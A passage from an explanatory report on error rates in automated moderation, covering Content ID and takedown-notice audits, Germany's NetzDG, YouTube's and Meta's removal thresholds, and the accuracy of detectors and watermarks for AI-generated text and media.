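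Content ID is far more precise than the billion-message detector, which had a precision of 0.09%, partly because the material it looks for is common. Arnórsson and colleagues estimate that at least half of YouTube's roughly 15 billion videos contain music, and much of that music belongs to someone other than the uploader. Copyright filters therefore mostly avoid the low precision that comes from searching for rare material, and their mistakes have other causes.

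### Do few disputes mean few errors?

Rightsholders can reply that uploaders dispute fewer than 1% of claims, which suggests that the claims are right. This argument has some merit, because finding copies of particular recordings is easier than judging whether a message is abusive, and most people who use a hit song in a holiday video know that they don't own it.

But a low dispute rate is good evidence of accuracy only if uploaders usually contest wrong claims. The same dispute rate is consistent with very different error rates. Suppose that in 2024 claimants dropped every wrong claim that an uploader contested, and no valid ones. If uploaders contest half of the wrong claims they receive, then 0.7% of all claims are wrong. If they contest one in ten, the figure is 3.5%, or 77 million claims a year. If they contest one in fifty, it is 17.5%.

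Uploaders have several reasons not to dispute a claim. Many don't know the rules. In one survey, about 75% of fan creators were unfamiliar with the DMCA, according to the Copyright Evidence Wiki's entry on Fiesler and Zacher (2021). Uploaders also risk losing the video and receiving a copyright strike against their channel if the claimant rejects an appeal and sends a valid removal request, according to YouTube's *Dispute a Content ID claim*. And those whose videos earn very little money have little to gain from a dispute. Experiments on appeals have also found that people are reluctant to contest wrong removals.

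YouTube also has a public web form through which any copyright owner can request a video's removal. TorrentFreak reports that uploaders contested 9.9% of these removals in 2025, nearly twenty times the rate for Content ID claims. The web form requests are less accurate than Content ID claims, which weakens this comparison as evidence against the rightsholders. YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the web form requests to be probable false claims of ownership, and attempted abuse was more than ten times as common there as in YouTube's other copyright tools. The higher dispute rate could come from less accurate requests, from uploaders having more to lose, or from both.

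A better test is to upload material whose legal status is known. Arnórsson and colleagues did this with thousands of blank-screen videos, which they kept private so that only Content ID would scan them. The soundtracks in one batch of 790 were freely licensed recordings of classical pieces whose copyright had expired. YouTube's rules exclude recordings under these licences from Content ID. A perfect system would have claimed none of the 790 videos, but Content ID claimed 359, or 45%.

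The 45% is an actual false positive rate, but for nearly the hardest material possible. Two good performances of the same Bach suite sound much alike, and every claim in this batch was for a different recording from the one in the video. The rate can't be applied to YouTube as a whole, where many lawful uploads contain nothing that resembles a reference file. It does expose the flaw in the rightsholders' argument, because old classical recordings make up such a small part of 2.5 billion claims that a museum or an amateur pianist could face nearly even odds of a wrong claim without any visible effect on the overall dispute rate.

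The researchers also uploaded excerpts from 4,000 protected recordings, and Content ID claimed only 55% of them. It caught about 90% of the music from major labels and roughly half of the rest. When it did make a claim, it named the correct work 97.9% of the time. (The 55% and the 45% come from different kinds of music, so they don't form a single operating point.)

The matching software in YouTube's Content ID is good, and most of the problems come from its reference database. Many smaller labels have no reference files there, which explains a large share of the missed matches. YouTube also doesn't ask rightsholders when a copyright expires, so a claim can continue after the work has entered the public domain. Expiry dates can also differ between countries. Shostakovich's First Symphony is in the public domain in the United States but protected in the EU until 2045, and the audit found that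 Content ID did not reliably account for such differences.

### One bad file, thousands of bad claims

YouTube has described a case in which a news channel submitted public-domain NASA footage of a Mars rover as its own reference file. Content ID then made claims against other news channels and creators who had used the footage, and even against NASA's own channel. The software recognised the footage correctly, but because the reference file was wrong, it made a mistaken claim against every matching video. YouTube, quoted by TorrentFreak, says a single bad reference file can affect "hundreds or even thousands of videos", which is one reason it limits Content ID to a few thousand approved rightsholders.

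If each bad file produced 1,000 wrong claims, only 7,700 bad files would account for all the claims that rightsholders gave up in 2024. These errors are easy to fix once somebody finds the file, but until then they keep affecting the same sort of user. A better fingerprinting algorithm would not prevent them.

Takedown software can multiply a mistake in the same way. Seng found that between August and December 2011, the film and television company NBCUniversal sent Google 132,299 removal requests that named one of its employees as the copyright owner. Google rejected 2.4% of them. Many of the targeted links may have infringed NBCUniversal's rights anyway, but the false statement went out for months without anyone correcting it.

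### Checking takedown notices

*Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016) is the most detailed audit of notices. The researchers drew a random sample of 1,826 removal requests from the more than 108 million that a public archive received over six months in 2013. Nearly all the archived requests had gone to Google's web search, and all the sampled ones appeared to come from automated systems. The researchers and a team of law students then compared each link with the work it allegedly infringed.

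In 4.2% of takedown requests, the link plainly led to something other than the copyrighted work. At that rate, the whole archive would contain about 4.5 million such requests. One request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted the film *The House of Usher*, and another, for the television series *Girls*, targeted an episode of *New Girl*. A request to protect Bill Maher's talk show *Real Time* pointed to page 280 of the search results for "real estate agent".

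Altogether, 28.4% of the requests were of questionable validity. The largest group, 15.4% of the sample, may not have met the Act's formal requirements, nearly always because the request didn't clearly identify the work or the copy at issue. Another 7.3% targeted possible fair uses, such as remixes and covers, and 2.3% concerned trademarks or other matters outside copyright.

These percentages don't measure how often lawful material was removed, though they are often repeated as if they did. For example, one request named the film *An Officer and a Gentleman* but targeted *Anchorman*. Both films belong to Paramount, the company behind the request, so the copy was probably illegal even though the notice was wrong. More than two-thirds of the requests concerned torrent and file-search sites, where infringement is common. Urban and colleagues could only flag possible fair uses, because judging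 fair use properly takes more facts than a link provides. The share of requests that hit lawful material is probably well below 28%, but the audit doesn't show how far below.

Nova Southeastern University's *Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection* objects that Google helped pay for Urban and colleagues' study and that most of the notices in its sample were sent to Google. Urban and colleagues disclosed the funding and said that no funder had influenced the work. They also warned that their sample, which contains no notices to YouTube, for instance, did not represent other services.

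Seng makes the more technical objection that many infringing copies had gone by the time the reviewers opened the links, so the pages still available were more likely to be lawful. That would have inflated the error rate if the researchers had counted only the pages they could open. But they kept the missing pages, about 26% of the sample, and assumed that those requests were valid unless something else showed otherwise. The missing pages are therefore more likely to have lowered the measured error rate than raised it. Pages that changed after the notice went out are a bigger worry, especially pages of search results.

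Seng's own audit avoids the problem by testing only what a computer can check. It covers some three million notices that Google received between 2011 and 2015. At least 9.8% of them contained a request with no link to remove. Seng also found 2.74 million requests, or 0.23% of the total, aimed at Megaupload and other file-sharing sites more than 90 days after those sites had closed or stopped sharing files. About a third of the thirty largest senders made no such requests, so the mistake was avoidable. Asking Google to remove a dead link does not harm lawful speech, but it suggests that the sender never looked at the page, even though every notice includes a statement that it is accurate.

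Takedown requests sent by people are not necessarily more accurate than those sent by software. Urban and colleagues also checked 1,732 requests to Google's image search, which came mostly from individuals and small businesses. They found 70.2% of these questionable, or 36.8% after excluding one person who had sent more than half of them. In TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are "Questionable"*, Karaganis said that human senders are worse on average, and that the problem with automation is that its volume makes meaningful review difficult or impossible.

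Sites that receive few notices can still review each one. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet told a US Senate committee about a non-profit archive of more than four million fan-made works that receives less than one notice a month. Volunteer lawyers read each notice carefully and find most of them invalid, as one would expect if infringing copies are rare in the archive.

### What a wrong claim costs

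Rightsholders chose to take the advertising revenue in more than 90% of Content ID claims in both 2024 and 2025. Those videos stay online, but the uploaders lose the revenue. During a dispute, YouTube holds the revenue and later pays it to whichever side wins.

Content ID claims usually involve small sums. YouTube had paid rightsholders more than $9 billion through the system by the end of 2022, according to Google's *Highlights from the YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, and more than $12 billion by the end of 2024. Content ID made about 4.2 billion claims over those two years, so the average claim earned rightsholders roughly 70 cents. This estimate is imprecise because both totals are rounded and older claims continue to earn money. A few videos also earn far more than the average.

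When a claim only transfers money, a correct claim gives the owner about as much as a wrong one takes from an uploader, so *B* and *C* in the break-even formula are about equal. A filter with negligible running costs then does net good if more than half of its claims are correct. Content ID would meet that threshold even if 17.5% of its claims were wrong.

Blocking a video does more harm than redirecting its revenue, because the audience loses the video as well. If claims that don't redirect revenue are wrong as often as those that do, they made up as many as 770,000 of the 7.7 million claims abandoned in 2024, though some of these only tracked viewers. YouTube also blocks claimed vertical videos of one to three minutes whether or not the rightsholder chose to block them, according to its *Learn about Content ID claims*. The uploader of a blocked video can skip the first stage of the dispute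 and appeal at once. The claimant then has seven days to answer instead of 30, but even a week may be too long for a video about the news.

Creators hold back some lawful material before any filter can check it. *We Learn Through Mistakes* (Dergacheva and Katzenbach, 2023) found that most of the social media creators interviewed censored themselves, avoided certain material or altered their work before posting it because they feared copyright penalties. Being unable to use the appeal process also affected what they made. Interviews can't measure how often this happens.

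In *Privacy and Legal Automation*, Penney (2019) looked for the same effect on a larger scale, surveying more than 1,000 people and analyzing 500 Google blogs and 500 Twitter accounts that had received DMCA notices. The findings suggest that notices discourage people from a range of online activities, and that women and poorer people are probably more affected. The cautious wording is justified because the survey used hypothetical scenarios, as Penney explains in Osgoode Hall Law School's *Lumen Researcher Interview Series*, and people may respond to a real legal threat differently than they expect.

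The error rates above don't include this kind of deterrence, which can even make a filter look more accurate. If creators learn what triggers a claim and stop posting it, lawful or not, the filter has fewer chances to make a mistake, and its measured false positive rate may fall. Penney also found that telling people about their legal rights can reduce the effect, so doing this could recover some of the lost material without changing the filter.

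## Why do companies remove too much under takedown laws?

US copyright law makes it riskier for a website to ignore a takedown notice than to obey a mistaken one, and laws on hate speech and other illegal posts can create the same imbalance. A company penalized only for leaving illegal material up will decide how readily to remove material based on its own costs, even if removing less would be better for everyone else.

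### One-sided liability

Suppose people report 10,000 posts to a social network, and 2,000 of them are illegal. Leaving up an illegal post does five times as much harm to society as removing a legal one, so by the break-even formula, the network should remove any post with more than a one in six chance (about 17%) of being illegal. But each illegal post left up costs the company an average of $100 in fines and legal fees, while each legal post removed costs it $1, because a few annoyed users leave. Its cost ratio is 100 to 1, so it removes any post with more than about a 1% chance of being illegal.

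The table shows the results for a fairly good detector (area under the curve 0.92, with scores that form two bell curves of equal width). One unit of harm is one wrongly removed post, and the totals are rounded to the nearest hundred. The last column repeats the calculation with only 500 illegal posts among the 10,000.

| Cost ratio behind the threshold | Illegal posts left up | Legal posts removed | Total harm | Total harm with 500 illegal posts |
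|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company removes nothing | 2,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 to 1 | 759 | 362 | 4,200 | 1,800 |
| 5 to 1 (society's ratio) | 266 | 1,497 | 2,800 | 1,400 |
| 100 to 1 (the company's ratio under the law) | 9 | 5,831 | 5,900 | 4,200 |

When the company uses its own ratio instead of society's, it removes 257 more illegal posts and 4,334 more legal ones. That is about 17 legal posts for each additional illegal one, and society would accept only five. If the company used to consider removing a legal post as bad as leaving up an illegal one, the law has made things worse. If it used to ignore every report, the law is an improvement when one report in five is valid, but not when only one in twenty is.

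According to a review of over-removal research from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, the cheapest and safest response to a removal request is to comply without checking it. In 2004, the group Bits of Freedom posted a famous nineteenth-century essay, long out of copyright, with ten Dutch internet providers and then sent them false copyright notices. Seven took the essay down. But those providers had little to lose by removing one customer's essay. A social network makes money from its users' posts, so its incentive to remove them without checking is probably weaker.

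The review also describes an experiment by Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec that made wrongful removals costly. Creators could challenge a removal before an independent body by putting down a deposit, which they got back at the platform's expense if they won. The results suggest that this would discourage blanket removals and significantly increase the number of correct decisions, as the model predicts.

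### Why short deadlines favour automation

Reports don't arrive evenly. Suppose a network normally receives 1,000 a day but gets 5,000 on the day after a terrorist attack, and each reviewer can check 100 a day. With a week to decide on each report, 11 reviewers can work through the backlog without missing a deadline. With 24 hours, the network needs 50, and 40 of them have nothing to do on a normal day. Software costs little more to run on the busy day than on a normal one, so a shorter deadline makes software more attractive even if its decisions are worse.

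Deadlines also leave companies less time to check whether a threatening sentence is a song lyric or whether an accusation is true. Germany's law gave companies 24 hours to act in the clearest cases, and the US TAKE IT DOWN Act gives them 48 hours to remove intimate images posted without consent. In *Moderating Hate or Moderating Rights?*, Alkiviadou (2025) argues that tight deadlines, unclear law and reliance on AI together lead companies to remove lawful speech.

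### Germany's Network Enforcement Act

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took effect in October 2017 and applied to social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. When someone complained about a post, the network had to remove it within 24 hours if it was obviously illegal under certain sections of the criminal code. Other posts that were illegal under those sections generally had to be removed within seven days. The act didn't require networks to search for illegal posts, so it was a takedown law, not a filtering mandate. Fines could reach €50 million. *Germany's NetzDG* (Echikson and Knodt, 2018) reports that critics expected the act to cause over-removal because it set no penalty for deleting legal posts.

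The German government found no sign of over-removal in its official evaluation (Bundesregierung, 2020). Its main evidence was that networks had removed only about 20% of the posts people complained about. Echikson and Knodt found similar rates for early 2018, with 21.2% at Facebook and 10.8% at Twitter.

These rates are good evidence against the most extreme version of the model. With the detector in the table, a company with a 100-to-1 ratio would remove 78% of reported posts, or 46% if only one in twenty were illegal. The actual rates may be lower partly because the government's guidelines reserve fines for "systemic failure", so a network isn't fined for wrongly leaving up a single post. Users can also go to court to have posts restored.

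But a low removal rate doesn't show that the removals were correct. If only 5% of the reported posts were illegal, at least three-quarters of the removals were wrong. The evaluation included no independent check of the posts, and the government acknowledged that it could not judge the quality of the networks' decisions.

Marc Liesching and colleagues' *Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung* (2021), an independent study, set out criteria for over-removal and found indications of it. It also concluded that the NetzDG probably had no direct, significant effect. The Bundesregierung's *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes* (2021) answers questions from opposition members of parliament about the conflicting evaluations.

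In the first half of 2018, YouTube removed 58,297 items after complaints under Germany's Network Enforcement Act. It attributed 27.7% of these removals to the act and the rest to its own rules. In the second half of 2020 it removed 73,477 items after such complaints, but attributed only 2.5% of the removals to the act. Networks often check a post against their own rules first and consider German law only if the post passes. The share attributed to the act may have fallen because YouTube's rules expanded to cover what the law bans, or because its staff started to classify the same posts differently. In either case, the act may still have led to the removals, because YouTube might never have looked at those posts without the complaints.

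The same problem affects the lowest estimate of the act's impact, which comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group that opposes such laws. Wagener and Cade, in *Government Mandates to Remove Content Are Ineffective, Costly, and Anti-Competitive*, count 2.71 million complaints to YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and Twitter in 2022. The companies removed 422,692 posts, but CCIA attributes only 5,138 of these removals to the act because the other posts also broke the companies' own rules. The German government estimates yearly compliance costs at €20.4 million, which works out to €3,978 per removal if divided by 5,138, or €48 if divided by all 422,692. The true figure depends on how many posts the companies would have found and removed without the act, which CCIA doesn't estimate.

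CCIA also reports that 84.4% of the complaints were "false positives", meaning the companies rejected them. This figure doesn't measure how often the companies removed legal posts.

Wagener and Cade's staffing figures suggest that the deadlines didn't force YouTube to automate its handling of complaints. YouTube had 77 people for 233,440 complaints in the second half of 2022, or about 16 complaints per person per day. It told the German government that people usually made the final decision. A company may still have scanned posts automatically to avoid complaints, but the act's transparency reports can't show this because, as the government pointed out, nobody can complain about a post that software has already removed.

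### Deleted comments in three countries

*Preventing "Torrents of Hate" or Stifling Free Expression Online?* (2024) examined comments deleted from 60 large Facebook pages and YouTube channels belonging to politicians and media companies in France, Germany and Sweden. It comes from The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that campaigns for free expression. For two weeks in each country in the summer of 2023, software collected comments every eight to ten minutes and recorded which ones disappeared. Of the 1,276,731 comments collected, 43,497 disappeared. Legal experts from each country then judged random samples of the deleted comments.

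| | Facebook comments deleted | Share of those that were legal | YouTube comments deleted | Share of those that were legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 0.58% | 99.7% | 11.46% | 98.9% |
| France | 1.19% | 92.1% | 7.23% | 87.5% |
| Sweden | 0.46% | 94.6% | 4.07% | 94.6% |

On average, more than 56% of the deleted comments were ordinary opinions that attacked no one. The Future of Free Speech suggests that companies' fear of fines may explain why such a high share of the comments deleted in Germany were legal.

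The biggest problem with this interpretation is that platforms may lawfully ban legal speech. The lawyers correctly counted spam as legal, for example, but few people would call its removal a mistake. The researchers also couldn't tell whether a comment had been deleted by the platform, by the politician or newspaper that ran the page, or by its writer, perhaps after noticing a typo. Mchangama (2024), who heads the think tank, acknowledges this in *Most Comments Deleted From Social Media Platforms in Germany, France, and Sweden* and lists other possible causes, including platforms' broader hate speech rules and concern for their reputations.

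The comparison between countries only partly supports the theory about fines. German YouTube channels lost the largest share of comments, but French Facebook pages lost twice the share that German ones did. An earlier study of five Danish media pages on Facebook found that 98.9% of deleted comments were legal, the same share as on German YouTube, although Denmark had no equivalent of NetzDG.

The Future of Free Speech also suggests that over-removal may be a bigger problem than under-removal. Its data can't show this, because the lawyers examined only deleted comments and nobody counted the illegal comments that stayed up.

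### YouTube without its reviewers

In spring 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's human reviewers at home. They normally checked much of what its software flagged and cleared millions of videos each quarter. As YouTube explained in *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), it chose to let the software remove videos that nobody had checked rather than flag less and miss more harmful videos. It knowingly accepted more mistakes on violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

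In the table below, the removal figures come from Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*, the appeals from MyJoyOnline, and the second-quarter reinstatements from TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*. The first-quarter reinstatements and the last row are calculations.

| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
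|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 165,941 | 325,439 |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | about 161,000 |
| Reinstatements per 1,000 removals | 7 | 14 |

This is close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one thing and researchers observe the result. Reinstatements roughly quadrupled while removals nearly doubled, so the extra removals were probably less accurate than the earlier ones.

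It is hard to tell how much accuracy fell, because uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals. If the appealed videos were typical, YouTube wrongly removed 1.5 million videos in the first quarter and 5.7 million in the second. About 4.2 million of the 5.3 million extra removals would then be mistakes, or nearly four for every additional correct removal. If instead every wronged uploader appealed, only about 120,000 of the extra removals were mistakes. The true number is probably somewhere in between, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they are right, but many never appeal.

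The comparison has other weaknesses. YouTube had removed 9 million videos in the second quarter of 2019, so removals in the first quarter of 2020 may have been unusually low. YouTube also stopped giving channels strikes for most videos it removed without human review, so uploaders had less reason to appeal. According to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020), 42% of the removed videos had no views, so many of the mistakes may have done little harm.

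No law forced YouTube to make this choice. The company considered missing harm to children worse than wrongly removing videos, and many people would agree. The episode is therefore better evidence of what happens when a platform lowers its threshold for removing videos than of why platforms lower it.

### Meta raises its thresholds

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, cut back its automated moderation in January 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that of the millions of posts the company removed each day in December 2024, one or two in every ten may have been removed by mistake. Meta decided to limit its automatic searches mainly to illegal and severe material and to rely more on user reports for the rest. It also switched off some inaccurate detectors, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal.

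By the end of March, Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States. By the next quarter, it had cut them by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). But a company can make fewer mistakes simply by removing less. Meta's *False Positive Volume* implies this when it explains that more removals mean more mistakes at the same precision. Meta removed less material in many categories, so the fall in mistakes doesn't show how much its precision improved.

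The table below shows how precision and one type of harmful content changed on Facebook. The later figures come from Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) and *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| | Share of removals that were correct | Prevalence of violent and graphic content |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 80–90% (Meta's overall estimate) | 0.06–0.07% |
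| Early 2025 | not published | about 0.09% |
| July to September 2025 | over 90% | 0.19–0.20% |
| April to June 2026 | about 91% | 0.20–0.21% |

Prevalence is the share of all content views that go to rule-breaking posts. Comparing the apparent tripling in the prevalence of violent content with the small rise in precision overstates the harm done by the new policy. Meta attributes much of the rise in the third quarter of 2025 to changes in how its reviewers label samples, and the latest rise to world events. The first rise, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09%, came before the labelling change. Meta attributed it partly to people sharing more violent posts and partly to its own effort to make fewer mistakes, so higher thresholds probably did let some harmful material through. The prevalence of bullying also rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%.

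Nightingale reports in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* that Facebook made 36.5 million wrongful removals in the third quarter of 2025, or about 400,000 a day, even with precision over 90%. Meta counts a removal as wrong only if the post didn't break Meta's rules, so the figure excludes removals of legal posts that did break them.

Fear of fines can't explain most of Meta's American mistakes, because US law gives platforms broad immunity for what their users post. Companies evidently also remove too much for other reasons, such as pressure from advertisers or badly tuned software. Better software can reduce both wrongful removals and missed violations. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* reports that new systems found more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers, with over 60% fewer mistakes.

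### The harm from removing too little

Before NetzDG, some companies ignored most complaints. In early 2017, the German youth protection group jugendschutz.net tested how social media companies handled users' reports of illegal posts. YouTube removed 90% of the posts, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. When the group reported the same posts under its own name, the companies removed nearly all of them. They could evidently recognise the posts as illegal, but had too little reason to act when an ordinary user complained. In the model's terms, their cost ratio was too low, and some liability for misses would have brought it closer to society's.

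*The Effect of Content Moderation on Online and Offline Hate* (Jiménez Durán, Müller and Schwarz, 2024) provides the strongest evidence that the act did some good. It compares German tweets about refugees before and after the act, using software that scores how offensive a text is. Among users who had posted the most offensive tweets beforehand, the average score fell by 19% relative to other users. The paper also compares towns by how many Facebook followers the far-right party AfD had there per person. Attacks on refugees fell by 1% after the act for each additional standard deviation in followers per person. The effect was twice as large for attacks by several people as for attacks by one, which suggests that the act made attacks harder to organise.

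A separate comparison with a weighted average of other countries suggests that the act prevented roughly 250 hate crimes a year. If that is right, there would be only about 1,700 wrongful removals for each hate crime prevented, even if all 422,692 removals in CCIA's figures for 2022 were mistakes. Someone who thinks a hate crime is more than 1,700 times as bad as a deleted post would consider that worthwhile. This calculation leaves out posts that software removed before anyone complained and posts that people never wrote because they feared removal.

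The fall in offensive tweets is also consistent with over-removal. The software measures rudeness, not illegality, and gives a middling score of 0.41 even to "I don't like refugees", which is a legal opinion. Jiménez Durán and colleagues found no sign that users talked more about censorship or avoided controversial subjects. But they did not measure the cost to free speech, which they say a full assessment would have to include.

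Companies can also remove too much and too little at the same time. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation*, from the independent body that reviews Meta's decisions, describes two cases in which Meta's software missed the context. It removed a Brazilian breast cancer awareness post because it showed nipples, and it left up a Polish post that used a picture of curtains in the colours of the transgender flag to encourage trans people to kill themselves.

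### How to separate the law from company policy

Studies of removed posts can't isolate the effect of a law unless they record who removed each post and under which rule. Germany's government planned to make networks disclose whether they removed a post for breaking their own rules or, after a later check, for breaking German law. That would help, but if a company tightened its own rules to avoid fines, the resulting removals would still look voluntary.

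Meta counts the posts it restricts only because of local law. It made more than 84 million such restrictions in the second half of 2024, nearly all under Indonesian rules that require it to block gambling content automatically and at scale. By the second half of 2025, the worldwide total had fallen to 27 million. Meta's integrity reports give no error rate for these restrictions, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the blocked posts were really about gambling.

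A better test would compare similar posts in places with and without the law, before and after it took effect. Jiménez Durán and colleagues cite a study by Andres and Slivko that made this comparison for right-wing Twitter users in Germany and Austria, but it measured how offensive the tweets were, not whether they were legal. Lawyers would need to judge random samples of removed and surviving posts without knowing which had been removed. If the law causes over-removal, the share of legal posts that disappear should rise more in Germany than in Austria. If the law also works as intended, the share of illegal posts that survive should fall. NetzDG's two-million-user threshold allows a similar comparison between networks just above and just below it.

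Researchers could also post material that lawyers had already judged legal, report it in several countries, and see where it disappeared. Because the posts would be their own, they could rule out deletion by the author. If they posted on their own pages, they could also rule out deletion by a page owner, which the three-country study couldn't do.

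## How well can AI-generated content be detected, and who must detect it?

Several laws now require companies to label AI-generated content or remove harmful fakes, so someone has to be able to recognise both. The best text detectors are now very accurate on unedited AI writing. Detectors of AI images, speech and video do well in laboratory tests but often fail on material that has circulated on social media.

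### Judging the content, reading a mark, matching a copy

One way to detect AI-generated content is to examine the content itself for traces of how it was made. A company trains a detector on human and AI examples until it learns differences such as unusually predictable wording in text or odd regularities in an image's pixels. This method needs no help from the AI tool's maker, so it is the only one that can be tried on any file. It fails when a new AI model leaves different traces, when compression removes the traces, or when a person writes the way an AI does.

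A *watermark* is a hidden pattern that the AI tool adds as it produces the content. A text generator, for example, can use a secret key to split its vocabulary in half before each word, differently every time, and slightly favour one half. Readers notice nothing, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. An ordinary 200-word text would contain about 100 of them, give or take seven, and the chance of it containing 140 or more is below one in 50 million. The designer of a watermark can therefore calculate its false positive rate in advance, which nobody can do for a detector based on style.

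A *signed origin record* is a note attached to a file, identifying the camera or program that produced the file. Its cryptographic signature shows whether anyone has changed the file or the note since.

Both kinds of mark are strong evidence when present, but their absence proves very little. A screenshot discards the origin record, heavy paraphrasing can destroy a text watermark, and someone who runs an open model on their own computer can switch the watermark off. Some tools never add one. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) looked for SynthID, Google's watermark, in 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 that people had posted on X. It found the watermark in only 36 of them, mostly because OpenAI was still introducing it at the time, and in none of the non-AI images.

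Matching compares a file with a list of known items, as YouTube's Content ID does for music. It can't tell whether an AI made something, but once a person has judged an item fake, software can find copies of it. It misses anything new and can miss altered copies. A wrong entry on the list produces a wrong match every time, as happened when a news channel registered NASA footage as its own.

### Text detectors since 2023

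The best-known finding about text detectors, that they often mistake non-native English speakers' writing for AI output, is now out of date. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven popular detectors on 91 human-written essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Liang's later thesis, *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), gives the average false positive rate as 61%. All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one. The detectors made almost no mistakes on 88 essays by American eighth-graders.

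The likely cause was that these detectors treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. When Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT improve the word choice in the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them as AI-written.

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three newer commercial detectors, Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and an older free one based on the RoBERTa model. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, novels and résumés, and had four AI models each write a matching set.

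They also proposed a way to compare detectors, which they call a *policy cap*. Whoever sets the policy chooses the highest false positive rate they will accept, adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within it, and measures how much AI text each one misses. The ranges below cover the four AI models.

| Detector | False positives at a threshold of 0.5 | Misses at that threshold | Misses with false positives capped at 1% | Misses with false positives capped at 0.5% |
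|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.05–0.3% | 0.1–0.35% |
| GPTZero | 0.7% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% | 100% |
| Originality.ai | 0.1% | 2.7–37% | 0.4–14% | 0.8–23% |
| RoBERTa | 95% | 0.5–1.8% | over 99% | over 99% |

RoBERTa's low miss rate in the third column is worthless because it flagged nearly everything. GPTZero is excellent with a cap of 1% but catches nothing with a cap of 0.5%, apparently because it gives almost every text a score close to zero or one. About 14 human passages scored as high as the AI ones, so no threshold could separate them, and the stricter cap allowed only nine human passages to be flagged. A regulator who lowered the cap by half a percentage point could therefore make a good product useless because of about five passages.

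Jabarian and Imas also tried a cap of 0.01%, but their sample is too small to test it, since one false flag among 1,992 passages is already 0.05%. The sample is too small to establish that Pangram's false-flag rate is zero, because a detector that wrongly flags one human text in 670 would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the passages. The capped results also somewhat overstate every tool's performance because the thresholds were tuned on the same passages used to test them.

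Short texts are harder to classify. On passages of under 50 words, false positive rates reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero in restaurant reviews, although there were few passages of each type.

Detectors miss more AI-generated text when someone tries to evade them. Jabarian and Imas ran the AI passages through StealthGPT, a "humanizer" that rewrites text to get past detectors. GPTZero then missed between 26% and 77% of the passages, depending on the type of text and the AI model, while Pangram never missed more than 5%.

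The research institute Epoch AI tried a method that needs no special software. It gave three AI models five passages by a known author and asked for a new piece in the same style. The June 2026 versions of Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai missed 10%, 11% and 18% of these imitations, though they had caught almost everything the same models wrote from a basic prompt. Scientific writing was the hardest to catch. Pangram missed 16 of 33 scientific passages by Google's Gemini. (Epoch AI counted a verdict of "mixed" as a miss. Counting it as a catch lowers Pangram's overall figure to 6%.)

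Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of 495 human-written passages as AI-generated, while Originality.ai flagged 19, 16 of which were published fiction. The best tools therefore rarely flag human writing, and the AI-generated text they miss comes disproportionately from people who tried to disguise it.

### Five essays per applicant

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on the essays in 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. Three of the six years they studied came before ChatGPT was in general use, so almost any essay flagged in those years was a false positive. They counted only GPTZero's high-confidence verdicts of "AI written".

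| Year of application | Essays wrongly flagged | Applicants with at least one essay wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| 2022 | 0.3% | 1.4% |

The last column is higher because each applicant submitted about five essays, and each essay was another chance of a false flag. If the errors were independent, a rate of 0.3% per essay would give 1 − 0.997<sup>5</sup>, or 1.5%, per applicant, close to the 1.4% that Isley and colleagues measured. The false flags were therefore spread over different applicants instead of falling repeatedly on a few people whose writing style triggered them.

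False flags become much more common under a looser rule that counts a "mixed" verdict at any level of confidence as AI use. Under that rule, GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.6% of essays and 6.8% of applicants in 2022. Pangram, also with "mixed" verdicts included, wrongly flagged 2.8% of essays and 11.9% of applicants that year.

By 2025, GPTZero was flagging at least one essay from 56% of applicants. If the earlier false positive rate of about 0.8% per applicant still held, at most one or two in every hundred flagged applicants were innocent. That share is low only because AI use was common. In a programme where only 1% of applicants used AI, about 44% of those flagged would be innocent, even if the detector caught everyone who did.

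Nobody can calculate the miss rate from these applications. There was practically no AI text to miss before ChatGPT, and nobody knows which later applicants used AI, so an essay that passes could be honest work or a miss. Isley and colleagues point to low miss rates in earlier tests, but those tests mostly used unedited AI text, and applicants can edit theirs. The researchers think that 56% is probably an underestimate.

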